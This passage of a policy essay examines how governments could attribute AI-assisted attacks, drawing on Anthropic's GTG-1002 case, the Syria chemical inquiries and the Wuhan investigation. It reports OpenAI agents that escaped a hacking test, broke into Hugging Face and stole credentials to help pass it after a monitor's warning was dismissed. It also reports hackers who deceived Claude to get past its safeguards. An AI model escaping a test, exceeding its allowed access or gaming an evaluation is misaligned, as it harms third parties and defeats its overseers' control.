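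An AI company can sometimes supply better evidence, because its records may show what a user of its hosted model typed, who paid and where the user connected from. But Amazon saw Artex users steal credentials for AI models and use them to look for more, so the account behind an attack may belong to another victim. The developer of an open-weight model gets no such records when other people run it. In July 2026 up to eight AI agents worked through 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days, and the Israeli firm that studied the attack could not tell which model the agents used. Lee, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, complains that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

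### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. They got into a handful. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and told victims and authorities. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002.

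Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in its attribution, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or which organisations they had targeted. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on public security tools and told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, so their methods alone would hardly have identified them. Anthropic presumably drew on account details and the choice of targets, though it could see only what the hackers did with Claude.

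When a reporter asked about the accusation on 14 November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details and rejected "groundless accusations" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Beijing would probably have said the same whatever Anthropic published. But neutral governments had no way to check the claim, which came from an American company that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold the details, since publishing them would have taught other hackers what to avoid.

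A month earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had similarly accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time, using 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons". The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in the announcement, according to Fortune (2025).

### Four days in July

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company worked out how the intruder got in and which passwords and keys it had taken, but could not tell who had sent it or which model it ran on. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police.

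The agents belonged to OpenAI. They had escaped from a test of hacking skills and gone looking for material that would help them pass it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and warned Hugging Face to change them.

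Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service. OpenAI, which made the matter public on 21 July, said these matches linked the two investigations within a day.

It took four days from the victim's disclosure to find the source, even though the two companies already did business with each other and OpenAI chose to admit responsibility. Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged the agents' behaviour in the same kind of test, but OpenAI's on-call staff decided there was no need to stop it. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, its engineers might have found an American company's server in their records but had no American contact to ask about it.

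The first public accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face also differed materially on how the models got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A foreign government would be unlikely to accept an inquiry whose scope the responsible company had set.

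### Syria

Governments have more experience investigating chemical weapons together. In 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate member states' reports of chemical or biological attacks. This Secretary-General's Mechanism has no permanent inspectors and relies on a roster of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. Its teams can't work in a country that refuses to let them in. In 2013 a UN team in Damascus confirmed that sarin-filled rockets had hit the suburb of Ghouta, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired them.

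Two years later the Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create a body that could assign blame. The Joint Investigative Mechanism brought together the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning those weapons. The investigators blamed Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas and the Syrian government for attacks with chlorine. In October 2017 they also blamed the government for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

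Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry three times in less than a month, and the inquiry closed that November. China abstained each time. Russian diplomats argued that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase the aircraft had supposedly flown from. Those were real gaps, but Russia also opposed sending the same investigators back to fill them on terms most of the Council would accept.

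No great power objected when the investigators blamed Islamic State, but the inquiry broke down over a client government. An American-Chinese inquiry into an AI-assisted attack might likewise work well enough against a terrorist group but collapse if the evidence pointed to North Korea.

In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let staff at the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. No country has a veto there. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, and O'Hanlon, in the Brookings collection, writes that a way to verify the treaty has been hard to find ever since. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia did this in 2022, demanding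 an inquiry into American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

### Wuhan

The search for the origin of COVID-19 depended on the consent of China, the country under suspicion. An international team under the World Health Organization (WHO) arrived in Wuhan in January 2021, spent two weeks in quarantine, and then worked with Chinese scientists for about two more. In their joint report, published in March, they called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The same day, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had had trouble getting raw data and that the possibility of an accident needed further investigation.

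In July 2021 China rejected a second phase of the WHO's inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. A new WHO expert group concluded in 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies remain divided, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. By 2025 each government was promoting its own account. The White House blamed a Wuhan laboratory, and Beijing suggested that the virus might have started in the United States.

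The evidence that might have settled where COVID-19 came from, such as samples from the earliest patients and from animals on sale in the Wuhan market, was available for only a few weeks. Investigators of an engineered outbreak would face the same problem. Governments would have to agree on access before the outbreak, because afterwards a government with something to hide could delay access until the evidence was gone.

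### What the two governments could prepare

The incident channel, which was still under construction in November, could carry an early denial if one power wrongly suspected the other of an attack. The denial alone would prove little, since a guilty government would send one too. It would be much more convincing with a detail the other side could check, as when Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had stolen the same credentials OpenAI had found. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they need the channel. A government that had already used the channel to admit an accident by one of its own companies would be easier to believe when it denied an attack.

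Rivals could compare evidence about an attack without handing over their files by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries appear on both their lists and nothing else. For example, an American AI company could list the servers and accounts used by people it had banned, a Chinese victim could list those found in the break-in, and both would learn only the matches. The method would fail if either side left entries off its list. It also wouldn't work if the attackers used an open-weight model, because the company would have no list of its users to compare.

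Companies would also have to keep the records for much longer than Anthropic's 30 days for Fable. The Nanjing contractors broke into American energy laboratories in September 2024, almost two years before the Justice Department seized their domains. Keeping everyone's conversations for years would harm privacy and give spies more to steal. A narrower rule could cover only accounts that a company had flagged or closed for attempted misuse, perhaps for the eight years that the new American policy sets for DNA suppliers.

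For physical evidence, the OPCW's practice is a good model. It splits samples among laboratories in different countries and mixes in blanks and decoys, so that no laboratory knows which is which. Laboratories qualify by passing regular tests. A government can still dispute the result. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the Russian foreign minister announced that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical. The OPCW was able to explain that this came from a decoy, and most governments believed it. American and Chinese laboratories could prepare by analysing the same harmless engineered DNA for the Secretary-General's roster.

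Shared standards for cyber evidence would be harder to write, because the best clues are often secret. The two governments could at least agree on what "high confidence" means and which facts an accuser should publish. Joint exercises would show whether the standards worked. An organiser could stage a break-in with planted clues and ask American and Chinese analysts, separately, to name the culprit. Each government would learn how often the other's analysts accused the wrong party, without anyone accusing a real country.

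### Reasons to leave it unclear

A government that publicly names an attacker comes under pressure to respond. Over the summer of 2026, refrigerators failed overnight at shops on American military bases, much as they later did in France. American officials suspected Iran, but by November the Pentagon had not confirmed that the failures were a cyberattack, according to KJZZ. The United States was at war with Iran and may not have wanted to reveal what it could see on Iranian networks.

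Beijing has even more reason to want it unclear who hackers work for. It uses private contractors who can pass for ordinary criminals, much like the hackers Russia shelters. American agencies hack Chinese networks too, and they would not want to agree to a rule of evidence that could apply to them. Even China's public warnings can stop short of an accusation. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

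Rival governments should find it easier to agree when the attacker is a terrorist, because neither employs him and both would want him caught. But investigators would first have to rule out that a state was behind the attack. To help them, each government might have to show where its own hackers or laboratories had been active at the time, which governments guard closely.
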